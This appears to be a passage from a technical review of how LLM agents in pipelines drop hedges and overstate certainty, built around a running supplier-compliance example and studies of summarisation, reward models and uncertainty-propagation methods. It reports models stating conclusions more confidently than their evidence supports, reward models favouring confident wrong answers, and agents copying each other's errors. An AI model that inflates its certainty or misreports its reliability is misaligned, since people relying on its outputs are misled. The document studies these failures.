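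Peters and Chin-Yee compared some of the models' summaries of full medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. Press office writers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse than these experts.

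These figures measure how broad the models' claims were, not how often the models were wrong or distorted certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims, and a change of tense was enough to make a conclusion count as broad. They also noted that the broader claims often still contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may".

The newer models in the study tended to widen claims more than the older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. The Claude models stayed close to their sources. The last tests were in March 2025, and later models may not follow either pattern. A year later, Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the highest rates of certainty distortion in the news test by Belem and colleagues, which used a different task and measure.

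### Evidence from video transcripts and research abstracts

A summary can lose hedges without becoming more assertive in every respect. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a model summarise the transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe" and "I wonder", became much rarer as a share of all words, while formal ones, such as "it is considered that", became slightly more common. Words expressing certainty also became rarer.

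Some of the lost hedges may not have expressed real doubt. The list of conversational hedges included a Japanese equivalent of "kind of", which speakers often use as filler. A good summary should drop filler, but a simple count of lost hedges doesn't distinguish it from genuine warnings.

The summaries nevertheless affected the next model, which labelled each video as sound or misleading. It missed one of 64 misleading videos when given full transcripts, but 32 when given summaries. It also wrongly flagged six of the ten sound videos when given transcripts, but only two when given summaries. Wake and colleagues suggest that summarising made misleading talk look more coherent and authoritative. The loss of hedges may have contributed, as may the loss of emotional language and personal stories, but the experiment did not test these separately.

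Research abstracts provide a much larger sample but weaker evidence about the cause. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared the abstracts of 16,754 machine-learning papers from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with those of 28,192 later ones. Hedges fell about 23%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed almost level. Hedges also fell within each of the two conferences tested separately, so a change in the mix of conferences does not fully explain the drop.

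Jang and colleagues think this pattern fits AI writing tools that remove caution, but they did not identify which abstracts AI had helped to write. A rough calculation suggests that AI editing may not explain the whole drop. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied here and the other abstracts still averaged 1.88 hedges per 1,000 words, the AI-modified ones would need almost no hedges to bring the overall average down to 1.45. AI use in these papers may well have been more common than the estimate, especially by 2025, or people may have started to hedge less for other reasons.

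### Asking a model to keep the hedges

Belem and colleagues tested whether prompting could reduce certainty distortion on the science tasks. They added three instructions one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

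The first two instructions reduced changes, but the remaining changes still leaned towards greater certainty. Only the third brought increases and decreases roughly into balance, and about 40% of the sentences still changed. If a system overstates one supplier's compliance and understates another's, the manager has wrong information about both. A developer who monitored only average certainty would miss these errors because they offset each other.

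Du and colleagues' guarded prompt raised the share of certainty levels preserved by 12 to 19 percentage points in summaries and by 7 to 10 in patient versions. Besides the sentence about hedges, the prompt included instructions to add no new facts or interpretations and to stay close to the original level of detail, so the improvement may not come from that sentence alone.

A general request for accuracy is less dependable. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled compared with a simple request (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). The number of medical summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 46 to 87 out of 100 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee speculated that mentioning inaccuracies might cause them, much as telling people not to think of something makes them think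 of it, but they did not test this.

These results suggest that a prompt should name what the model must keep. In the supplier case, the analysis agent's prompt could require it to carry over any probability and any failed check, instead of just asking it to be accurate. But even the best result with the guarded prompt left more than a third of the diagnoses without their original level of certainty, so a prompt alone would be a weak safeguard for a contract.

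Studies disagree about the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that distortion of certainty was 9% to 20% higher at temperature 0 than at 1, and most of the extra changes were toward greater certainty. The two experiments used different models and measured different things, so both could be right. Du and colleagues ran all their rewriting tests at temperature 0, and the models still made about two in five diagnoses definite when given only the basic prompt.

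## Where in a pipeline is doubt lost, and why?

Doubt can disappear when a format makes an agent commit to one answer, when the agent leaves it out of its message, when the next agent reports confidence only in its own step, or when a claim arrives through a channel that later agents trust. Researchers have tested some of these causes much better than others.

| Cause | Where it acts | Support |
|---|---|---|
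| The format holds only one answer | As the claim leaves the model | A mathematical argument and small experiments |
| Training rewards plain statements | In the wording of the message | Experiments on reward models, but not on pipelines |
| The receiver's confidence covers only its own step | In the next agent | A controlled two-agent experiment |
| A trusted channel makes the claim look established | Between software components | An argument, with indirect experimental support |

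### Inside the model, across the system, among people

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies signs of doubt by who or what uses them. The model uses quantities such as the probabilities of possible next words while it handles a single request. Other software components in the system use signs of doubt too, for example to retry a search that found too little. Users, auditors and organisations use them to decide how far to rely on the output.

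In the supplier case, the research agent's uncertainty while composing its answer is at the model level, and the "60%" it sends to the analysis agent is at the system level. A warning in the approval request would have brought the doubt to the human level, but the analysis agent had already removed it.

To follow a sign of doubt from one level to another, Xia and colleagues write it as

u = ⟨s, o, d, r, (a, c)⟩

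In the research agent's message, the signal (s) is "60%", and it is about whether the certificate is valid (o). The signal is available in the message itself (r). The doubt is the research agent's (a), and the analysis agent (c) uses the signal to decide whether to check again (d).

Any of these can change at a handoff while the number stays the same. Xia and colleagues regard an unannounced change in o or d as the main failure at boundaries between components. If the analysis agent had written "the supplier is 60% likely to be compliant", it would have kept the number but applied it to the supplier instead of one document. This would be an overstatement if the company had other safety rules that nobody had checked.

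Some changes help the reader. In an example from the same survey, a staff member asks an AI assistant whether to approve a laptop purchase for a contractor, and the assistant finds rules for employees but little about contractors. Its doubt about its draft answer becomes a warning that the policy coverage looks incomplete and that a person should review the case. The warning is no longer about the draft, but the staff member can learn from it what is missing.

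### Formats that hold one answer

A search tool takes one query, and a form may take only "compliant" or "non-compliant". Shi and colleagues argue that such formats erase doubt because an agent sends the same thing whether it barely preferred an option or was sure of it.

The paper uses a probability distribution π over possible outputs to describe an agent that is about to act. The interface is a function Φ that turns this distribution into a single output, y* = Φ(π), for example by picking the most probable option. The table uses the paper's example of two agents choosing among three search queries.

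| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query sent | Entropy before sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident agent | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Query 1 | 0.33 bits |
| Undecided agent | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Query 1 | 1.58 bits |

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log₂ π(y)

With three options, H(π) can be at most 1.58 bits, so the undecided agent is close to choosing at random. A single query has zero entropy, so the interface discards all of H(π) in both cases. A later agent could try to estimate the doubt again, but any estimate g(y*) based only on the query will be the same for both senders.

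The proof is sound but applies only when the receiver sees nothing but the output. An agent that also reads the search results, or queries the registry directly, gains new evidence and may reach a better estimate than the sender's. It still would not learn that the sender nearly chose something else. That may not matter, because three nearly tied queries could be three wordings of the same question.

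The same thing can happen to evidence. In another example by Shi and colleagues, an agent must find where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent passes on only that Zimmer composed it and was born in Germany, so the next agent has no sign that the question was ambiguous.

Shi and colleagues tested how much doubt survives a handoff. They gave a small language model, Qwen-1.5B, questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The model searched the web and answered each question 20 times. They counted a question as uncertain if its answers differed widely in meaning. A separate predictor then had to identify the uncertain questions from what the model handed over.

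The predictor's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random uncertain question above a random certain one, so guessing scores 0.5. The predictor scored 0.62 with the answer alone, 0.67 with a numerical uncertainty score added, and 0.79 with a description of the doubt in words. Passing on part of the model's internal state, as Shi and colleagues propose, raised the score to 0.87.

The predictor's accuracy is less informative. Under one of the paper's thresholds, about 79% of the 600 questions that Shi and colleagues analysed counted as highly uncertain. If the predictor's labels used the same threshold, always answering "uncertain" would match the 79% accuracy of the predictor that read the description in words. The experiment also tested whether doubt can be recovered, not whether an agent would act on it.

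The receiver could not have inferred the doubt from the question's difficulty label, because the rate of high uncertainty was 78% for questions labelled easy, 82% for medium and 77% for hard.

Shi and colleagues also compared downstream agents' overconfidence with and without a signal of upstream doubt. The signal reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. But they do not explain how they scored overconfidence, and their appendix gives details only for the Qwen experiment. The comparison therefore adds little to the argument until someone repeats it with a documented method.

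*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) gives some independent support from an experiment on a different system. Its subagents report to an orchestrator, an agent that directs their work, using three fields. "State" covers progress, uncertainty and obstacles, "Request" proposes a change of course, and "Evidence" contains supporting results from tools. The researchers removed one field at a time and ran the system twice on GAIA2, a set of test tasks for agents. Removing any of the fields lowered success, and the drop was largest without "Evidence".

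"State" combines doubt with progress and obstacles, so we can't tell how much of its effect came from the doubt. The larger drop without "Evidence" may mean that an orchestrator benefits more from seeing the tool results than from the subagent's account of how things are going, though two runs are too few to be confident about which matters more.

The interface argument is strongest for forms and tool calls. A message in ordinary English can include "about 60% likely", so if the analysis agent wrote freely, it could have kept the number.

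### Training that penalises hedges

One reason an agent might leave out a hedge is that its training favoured plain statements. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters dislike hedges, the language model may learn to avoid them.

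In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4. The models' answers rarely expressed certainty or uncertainty unless the prompt encouraged it. When it did, 20% of the answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed uncertainty, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues examined models at different stages of training and the human ratings that developers use. They identified human feedback as a major cause, because the raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

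Reward models from that period had a similar bias towards stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a test that attached different confidence scores to otherwise identical answers. The reward models preferred the version with the higher score, even when the test set marked the answer as the worse of a pair.

The bias persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, four of which were at or near the top of a public ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and compared the scores, r, with the order they thought a capable reward model should produce:

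r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

All five models preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained on such scores could score higher by guessing confidently than by admitting doubt.

Fein and colleagues could remove much of the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers, over hedged answers and again over plain ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gave a direction p that represents hedging. For a new answer with internal state h, they subtracted the part that lies along p:

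h′ = h − (pᵀh)p

After this change, all five models penalised hedges less. They preferred plain wording on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording where they had ranked them wrongly. The original penalty was therefore probably not based on when a hedge is useful.

These experiments used questions with definite answers and one stock phrase to express doubt. A reward model might score "the registry did not answer" higher than that phrase because it gives the reader specific information. None of the three studies tested whether a bias in the reward model causes agents to drop qualifiers at handoffs.

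The rewriting results also show that training does not push every model in the same direction. In the news test by Belem and colleagues, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. Training pressure is a plausible cause of stripping, but a developer cannot assume that it affects a particular model.

Doubt can also be missing before the first handoff. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. The study did not test whether training caused this. If the research agent had been that overconfident, it might have reported the certificate as almost certainly valid, leaving little doubt for the later agents to lose.

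### The receiver's own confidence

A pipeline could in principle catch a lost qualifier if the next agent became less confident when it received a weakly supported claim. But common measures of a model's uncertainty are based only on how it produced its own output, such as how probable its words were or how much its answer varies over repeated runs.

That fits the relay experiment in *Lost in Communication*, which found a weak correlation between the subagent's and the orchestrator's uncertainty across tasks that involved recalling facts learned in training, estimating quantities and using tools. The correlation stayed weak when the relayed content was fixed, so a change in content cannot be the whole explanation, and the likely cause is the uncertainty measures themselves.

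The measures may describe the orchestrator's part of the work correctly despite the weak correlation. The error lies in treating the last agent's score as a score for the whole pipeline. Given only the answer, the predictor in the Qwen experiment also did little better than guessing, so a little of the earlier doubt may reach a receiver, but not enough to rely on.

The relay result concerns measured signals, and words can behave differently. An orchestrator could copy "about 60% likely" exactly and still score as very certain, because copying is easy. A manager reading the output would see the doubt, but a program that monitored only the orchestrator's score would miss it.

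*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) proposes a measure that takes earlier agents into account. It represents a run as a graph in which each output is a point, with arrows to it from the outputs the agent used as context. If two agents write back and forth, each message becomes a new point, so the arrows never form a loop. While the pipeline runs, the method estimates each output's overall chance of being wrong, including the chance that it inherited an error. This requires no extra training or repeated runs. In the supplier case, such a measure should show the recommendation as doubtful even if the drafting agent had no doubt about its own reasoning.

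### Tools and reviewing agents

A claim can also gain unearned trust from the channel that delivers it. Romanchuk and Bondar start from the idea that a claim P has support, or "warrant", only through observations and sound rules of inference:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

Here O is the set of observations behind the claim, and I is the set of rules that lead from them to P. A pipeline step strengthens the claim only if it adds a new observation or a rule that someone has independently shown to be correct, so sending the claim through another program is not enough by itself.

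They then assume that common agent software treats statements from agents and tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets statements from language models influence how firmly the system asserts a claim. Suppose an agent asks about its own conclusion using a "risk expert" tool that is a second language model. The software files the reply as an observation, as it would a database record. The agent then uses the reply to support its conclusion.

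In one of their examples, a language model tool suggests pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The software records the suggestion as an observation and then lets the system state the diagnosis outright. The certificate's 60% could disappear the same way if a "compliance expert" tool supplied it.

Romanchuk and Bondar say that, under their assumptions, this circular support is inevitable even with a better language model. Their remedy is to label tools by what they do. A sensor or database query observes the world, a sorting program computes something from observations, and a language model generates claims. The system should never count those claims as observations.

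The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it is weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests. The argument shows that the software allows a claim to support itself, but it doesn't show how often this misleads an agent. Romanchuk and Bondar say their result is about software design and cannot be tested statistically. Researchers could still test whether agents believe a sentence more when it carries a tool's label.

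The argument is also too strict about second opinions. Suppose an analysis is 60% likely to be right, and a reviewing agent approves 80% of correct analyses and 30% of faulty ones. After an approval, the chance that the analysis is right is

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.80

A review can provide evidence without any new observation when the fault is visible in the text, such as a wrong sum or a contradiction. But a reviewer without access to the registry cannot distinguish a valid certificate from an expired one. If it approves 80% of both, the chance that the certificate is valid stays at 60%, and marking the claim "validated" is misleading. Even for visible faults, a developer would have to measure the approval rates, because a reviewer with similar training may miss the same mistakes.

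A database query does not always deserve full trust either. A query that returns the March copy of the certificate is a real observation, but the certificate may have expired since then. In the design that Romanchuk and Bondar recommend, an observation counts as strong only if it also has the status "confirmed".

In the closest experimental evidence, from Hu, safety monitors approved more risky actions once a message had lost its "unverified" status. This supports the claim that missing status changes decisions, but it does not show that the channel matters. A direct test would give agents identical text, labelled as a registry result in half the cases and as another agent's guess in the rest.

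In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar tracked false statements rather than lost doubt. They planted errors at the start of a pipeline that turned raw figures into calculations, then prose, then conclusions that an editing agent had approved. The errors became harder to detect at each stage, and the chance that one escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first boundary to 48.3% at the next. Unsupported claims might become harder to spot in the same way, but the experiment did not test that.

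### Recovering doubt at a later stage

Xia and colleagues argue that governance among people cannot restore a signal that the system has lost. This is true if people receive only the final message.

People often have other options, though. Someone could find the original message if the developer saved it, or the manager could phone the registry and get better evidence than the research agent had. But they would need a reason to look, and an approval request that expresses no doubt doesn't give them one. A company could instead require a registry check for every new supplier, however confident the request sounds. That would work even when nobody knows where the pipeline lost the doubt, but the company would also pay to check suppliers whose certificates an agent had already confirmed.

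## How should doubt combine over several steps?

A conclusion that rests on a doubtful claim should carry both doubt about the claim and doubt about the step from the claim to the conclusion. Probability theory gives an exact rule for combining them if someone can supply the numbers.

Let A be the premise "the certificate is valid" and C the conclusion "the supplier meets our safety rules". Either A is true or it isn't, so the probability of C is the sum of two cases:

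P(C) = P(C and A) + P(C and not A)

Write P(C | A) for the probability of C if A is true. The probability that both hold is then P(A) × P(C | A), and the same goes for the other case, so

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

The research agent put P(A) at 0.60. Suppose the analysis agent thinks the supplier is 95% likely to comply if the certificate is valid, because there is a small chance that it doesn't cover these particular parts. If the certificate is not valid, a 10% chance of compliance remains, because the supplier may hold a newer one that the research agent never found. Then

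P(C) = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61

An analysis agent that takes the premise as given reports 0.95. This is the correct probability of compliance *if* the certificate is valid, but the manager will read it as the overall probability and see a 5% risk of signing with a non-compliant supplier when the risk is 39%.

Now suppose the rules accept no other certificate. The conclusion then needs its premise, so P(C | not A) is zero and the result falls to 0.57. Since P(C | A) can't exceed 1, a conclusion that needs its premise can't be more probable than the premise. No later agent can justify a probability above 0.60 without new evidence about the certificate.

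This limit does not hold for every conclusion. The 0.61 is slightly above 0.60, and if the supplier had an 80% chance of complying in some other way, the result would be 0.89. A rule that caps a claim's confidence at that of its weakest premise would wrongly reject both figures.

Agents are probably least likely to state P(C | not A), because doing so means working out what follows if their own input is wrong. Without it, the other two numbers only narrow P(C) to between 0.57 and 0.97, though reporting that wide range is still more honest than reporting 0.95.

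In a longer pipeline, C becomes the premise of the next step and the same rule applies. If signing is the right decision 90% of the time with a compliant supplier and never with a non-compliant one, the drafting agent's recommendation to sign has a 0.61 × 0.90 = 0.55 chance of being right.

### Multiplying the confidence of each step

A common shortcut is to multiply the confidence of every step. For ten steps at 0.95 each, this gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which is the chance that all ten are right if their errors are independent. If the errors are dependent, the chance can be higher or lower.

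| How the errors fall | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 0.60 |
| All in the same runs | 0.95 |
| Never two in the same run | 0.50 |

In every row, each step is right 95% of the time, so each step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Any formula that uses only the ten confidences gives the same result for every row.

With two steps, the missing quantity is easy to see. If the steps are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

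P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each have a 0.90 chance of being correct and their errors are independent, the chance that both are correct is 0.81. That chance rises to 0.855 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and to 0.90 if the errors are perfectly correlated.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, bound the error of the plain product in terms of these correlations. They also found that errors at different steps were linked in real agent runs of up to 50 steps from four models. One would expect this when each step builds on the agent's earlier output, since misreading a document at step two can cause errors in every later step. When errors cluster like that, the plain product is too pessimistic.

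Multiplication is exact when each number is the probability that a step is right, given that the earlier steps were right. The 0.60 × 0.95 in the supplier case is correct for this reason. Before multiplying, a developer has to know whether an agent's number is conditional in this way, and they can't tell from a bare "confidence: 0.95". The product is also the chance that *every* step is right, which can be lower than the chance that the final answer is right, because a later agent may correct a mistake or the mistake may not affect the answer.

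A good average over a long run can be misleading. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and pooling all the steps hid overconfidence late in the runs.

### Counting one estimate three times

A different kind of error arises when several agents report on the same claim. Suppose the research agent stores its estimate of 0.60 in a shared memory, and the analysis and drafting agents each copy it into their own reports. An agent that merges the reports then has three estimates of 0.60.

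The standard way to merge independent estimates uses odds, the chance for a claim divided by the chance against it. An estimate of 0.60 has odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. If the claim was as likely as not before anyone looked (an even prior), the odds from independent evidence multiply:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, and 3.375/(1 + 3.375) = 0.77

The only evidence is still one copy from March, so the right answer is still 0.60. With ten copies of the estimate, the same calculation would give 0.98.

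The arithmetic would be fine if the three agents had looked at separate evidence, say the supplier's insurer, an outside auditor and the old certificate. The merging agent can't tell from three identical numbers whether the evidence was separate, so it needs to know where each estimate came from and should count each source once.

It also needs to know the prior. In general,

final odds = prior odds × the product of (each estimate's odds ÷ prior odds)

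If 80% of certificates of this age are valid, the prior odds are 4, and an agent that started there and ended at 60% must have found evidence against validity. Three such findings from separate sources give odds of 4 × (1.5/4)³ = 0.21, a probability of about 0.17. An agent that assumed an even prior would get 0.77, even though all three findings count against validity.

Agents can share errors without copying from each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models used as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a group of ten. They calculated that the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for n equally correlated sources gives nearly the same figure:

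n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies, so a second opinion from another provider may help less than it seems. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, ignoring the shared errors made one look significantly better when a correct analysis found no significant difference.

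### Agreement after agents have talked

When agents read each other's answers before settling on their own, their agreement becomes even harder to interpret. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested panels of agents on five sets of questions. The agents answered alone or communicated in one of four arrangements: a debate, a chain, a tree, or a hub with spokes. The panel's answer was the one with the most votes, and the panel's confidence was the share of agents who voted for it.

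The vote share could be too low or too high. When agents answered maths problems alone, it understated how often the panel was right, because wrong answers tended to differ from one another. If two of five agents answer 12 and the others answer 7, 15 and 20, the vote share is only 40%, but 12 may well be right. When agents passed their answers along a chain on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the vote share was too high because the agents had persuaded one another of the same wrong answer.

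Across all the tests, the vote share differed from the panel's actual accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. Simple statistical corrections cut that gap to between 7 and 8 points but barely changed how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones. The corrections mostly map each vote share to a better number, so two panels with an 80% vote still get much the same score even if one reached it by copying.

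Huang and colleagues propose running the same agents again without letting them communicate, then comparing the two runs. If the agents agree only after talking, the method lowers its confidence. Overall, the method separated right from wrong answers better than the alternatives, but it needs the extra run and a set of questions with known answers. It also uses a label for the test each question comes from, which a real pipeline wouldn't have.

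Discussion can also raise each agent's own confidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tracked the confidence that agents reported as they deliberated. It rose by 5.5 points in discussions that ended with a correct answer and by 10.5 points in those that ended with a wrong one. Discussions that went wrong finished at nearly 90% confidence, and the correct ones finished slightly higher. The gap was about five points wider before the agents started talking, so a developer who wants to use stated confidence as a warning might do better to record it at the start.

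Copying probably explains part of this. Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *On the Uncertainty of Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found that agents built on LLaMA models tended to reuse other agents' answers without checking them, while those built on Qwen3 more often verified and revised them. The LLaMA models also had lower entropy, which normally suggests less doubt, yet they were less accurate.

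Larger groups do not reliably fix this. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents, which confidently adopted false claims with four of the eight models tested. The network's connectivity did not explain the outcome.

A group of agents' confidence still carries some information. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), accuracy rose from 74% at the lowest level of confidence to 90% at the highest. Confidence can therefore help decide what to check first, but one in ten of the most confident answers was wrong.

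### SAUP: weighting the steps

The probability rule needs numbers that agents rarely supply, so researchers have built methods that estimate the overall doubt from signals the models produce anyway. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, designed theirs for a single agent that repeatedly reasons, acts and reads the result. It combines the uncertainty U of each of N steps, multiplied by a weight W:

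U(agent) = √( (1/N) × Σ (WᵢUᵢ)² )

1. For each step, SAUP computes Uᵢ from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) that it wrote.
2. A second model measures how far the step has drifted from the question, and how poorly the search result fits what the agent was trying to do.
3. A statistical model uses those distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or badly off track, and sets the weight Wᵢ accordingly.
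4. The formula squares the weighted values, averages them and takes the square root.

Squaring the uncertainties gives large ones more influence on the result than they would have in an ordinary average. For three steps with uncertainties of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, each with a weight of 1, the formula gives 0.53. An ordinary average would give 0.37, and the last step alone would give 0.1.

The formula still dilutes doubt as a pipeline grows. If one step has a doubt score of 0.9 and nine have 0.1, the combined score is only 0.30, even if all nine depend on the doubtful one. The weights could offset this, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they will. By contrast, under the probability rule, a conclusion that needs a premise with probability 0.60 can't have a probability above 0.60, however many confident steps follow.

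Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on three models and three sets of questions. The scores below are AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions and model | Best method that looks at one step | Square-root formula, equal weights | SAUP with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 (8B) | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.771 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
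| MMLU, Llama 3 (8B) | 0.555 | 0.624 | 0.669 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.626 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3 (8B) | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.787 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.809 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions whose reasoning steps are left unstated. The learned weights helped a lot on StrategyQA, but the test had only 229 questions, so that result needs to be replicated. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o, the learned weights did slightly worse than equal weights, and giving later steps more weight did better than both, at 0.797.

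### UProp: a step's own doubt and inherited doubt

UProp asks how much of a step's uncertainty comes from earlier choices that could have gone differently. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, start from the entropy H of the step's output yₜ, given the task x, and split it in two:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + Σ I(yₜ ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The first term is the step's own doubt, or how much its output would still vary if every earlier output were fixed. The sum over the earlier steps captures the inherited doubt, using mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one output reduces uncertainty about another.

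Suppose that over many runs of the supplier example, the research agent reports "valid" 60% of the time, and the analysis agent concludes "compliant" in 95% of those runs and in 10% of the rest. The conclusion then has an entropy of 0.96 bits. Only 37% of that is the analysis agent's own doubt, and the other 63% comes from the research agent.

Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every path the agent could have taken. UProp takes a sample instead:

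1. At each step it generates ten possible outputs and picks one at random to continue from.
2. It carries on to the end of the task, then repeats the whole process until it has ten complete runs.
3. It estimates each step's own doubt from the probabilities of the sampled outputs.
4. It estimates the inherited doubt from how much the text of the alternatives at earlier steps differed from the output it picked. If all ten were nearly the same, the next step inherits little doubt.
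5. It adds up the two kinds of doubt, corrects for the number of steps and averages over the runs.

Duan and colleagues tested this with five models. On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp's average AUROC was 0.771, against 0.748 for the best alternative, which averaged the uncertainty of the steps. On StrategyQA it was 0.628 against 0.593, still not far above guessing. On the Linux tasks, leaving out the inherited part lowered AUROC by 4 to 7 points for every model. Leaving out the step's own doubt usually lowered it less.

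UProp can only detect doubt that shows up as variation between runs. In the actual supplier case, the registry would probably fail every time and the same March copy would come back, so the research agent might write "about 60% likely" in all ten runs. UProp would then measure almost no variation in that step and pass on almost no doubt.

### PropUQ-MAS: several inputs at once

SAUP and UProp follow one line of steps, but an agent often reads messages from several others. *PropUQ-MAS* handles this by calculating the chance of error r for each output v from the outputs p that fed into it:

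r(v) = 1 − (1 − u(v)) × Π (1 − α(p,v) × r(p))

Here u(v) is the chance that the agent makes a mistake of its own, and α(p,v) is the chance that it accepts message p if that message is wrong. The output is right only if the agent makes no mistake and accepts none from its inputs, so the formula multiplies the chances of avoiding each mistake. In practice, α is the agent's own rating, from 0 to 1, of how much it relied on each message.

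One of the test cases was a maths question about how many hours each of four painters worked. The right answer was 189. Two agents wrongly answered 47.25, with error estimates of 0.20 and 0.30, while a third got it right, with an estimate of 0.05. A summarising agent accepted the wrong answers at 0.90 each and the right one at only 0.30, and put its own chance of a mistake at 0.10. The formula gives

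r = 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.20) × (1 − 0.90 × 0.30) × (1 − 0.30 × 0.05) = 0.469

So the summariser's 10% doubt became 47% once it included what it had inherited.

Another case looks much like uncertainty stripping. A planner correctly worked out that 12 of 36 penguins were still sunbathing. A critic suggested 16, but with a 75% chance of being wrong. The next agent presented that suggestion as a "refined plan" with only 20% doubt of its own, and the final agent answered 16 with 10% doubt. When applied back through the messages, the formula gave a 74% chance that the final answer was wrong.

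In the supplier case, with an inherited error of 0.40, full acceptance and a 5% chance of a new mistake, the formula gives an error of 0.43. The conclusion therefore has a 0.57 chance of being right, the same as when it can be right only if its premise is true. Under the formula, an agent that accepts a false message is always wrong, so the result leaves out the 0.04 that brought the total to 0.61.

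The formula's other weakness is that it assumes inputs fail independently. If the three copies of the 0.60 estimate are fully accepted, it gives a chance of error of 1 − 0.60³ = 0.78. It counts one doubt three times and leaves only a 22% chance that the certificate is valid, whereas multiplying the odds gave 77%. Both results are wrong because both methods treat the copies as separate sources. Even when the sources are separate, the formula is better suited to a conclusion that needs all its inputs than to a vote, where agreement between independent agents should reduce doubt.

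The tests used groups of four agents on maths, medical and programming questions, with four open models and three arrangements of agents. The formula gave a higher AUROC than the final agent's own uncertainty score in most settings, by a median of about 7%. It gave a lower AUROC in a few, mainly on maths.

On medical questions with Qwen3 (8B) in a chain, the AUROC rose from 0.754 to 0.842. UProp scored 0.650 in the same setting and took about 11 seconds per question, compared with 1.3 seconds for PropUQ-MAS. However, *PropUQ-MAS* used its own implementation of UProp because no official code was available, so the comparison may be unfair.

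The acceptance ratings tracked how often agents repeated an error when an input was wrong, from 5% of the time at the lowest ratings to 97% at the highest. But setting every rating to 1 lowered the AUROC by 0.015 or less in eight of nine comparisons, so a developer could probably start without the ratings and still get most of the benefit.

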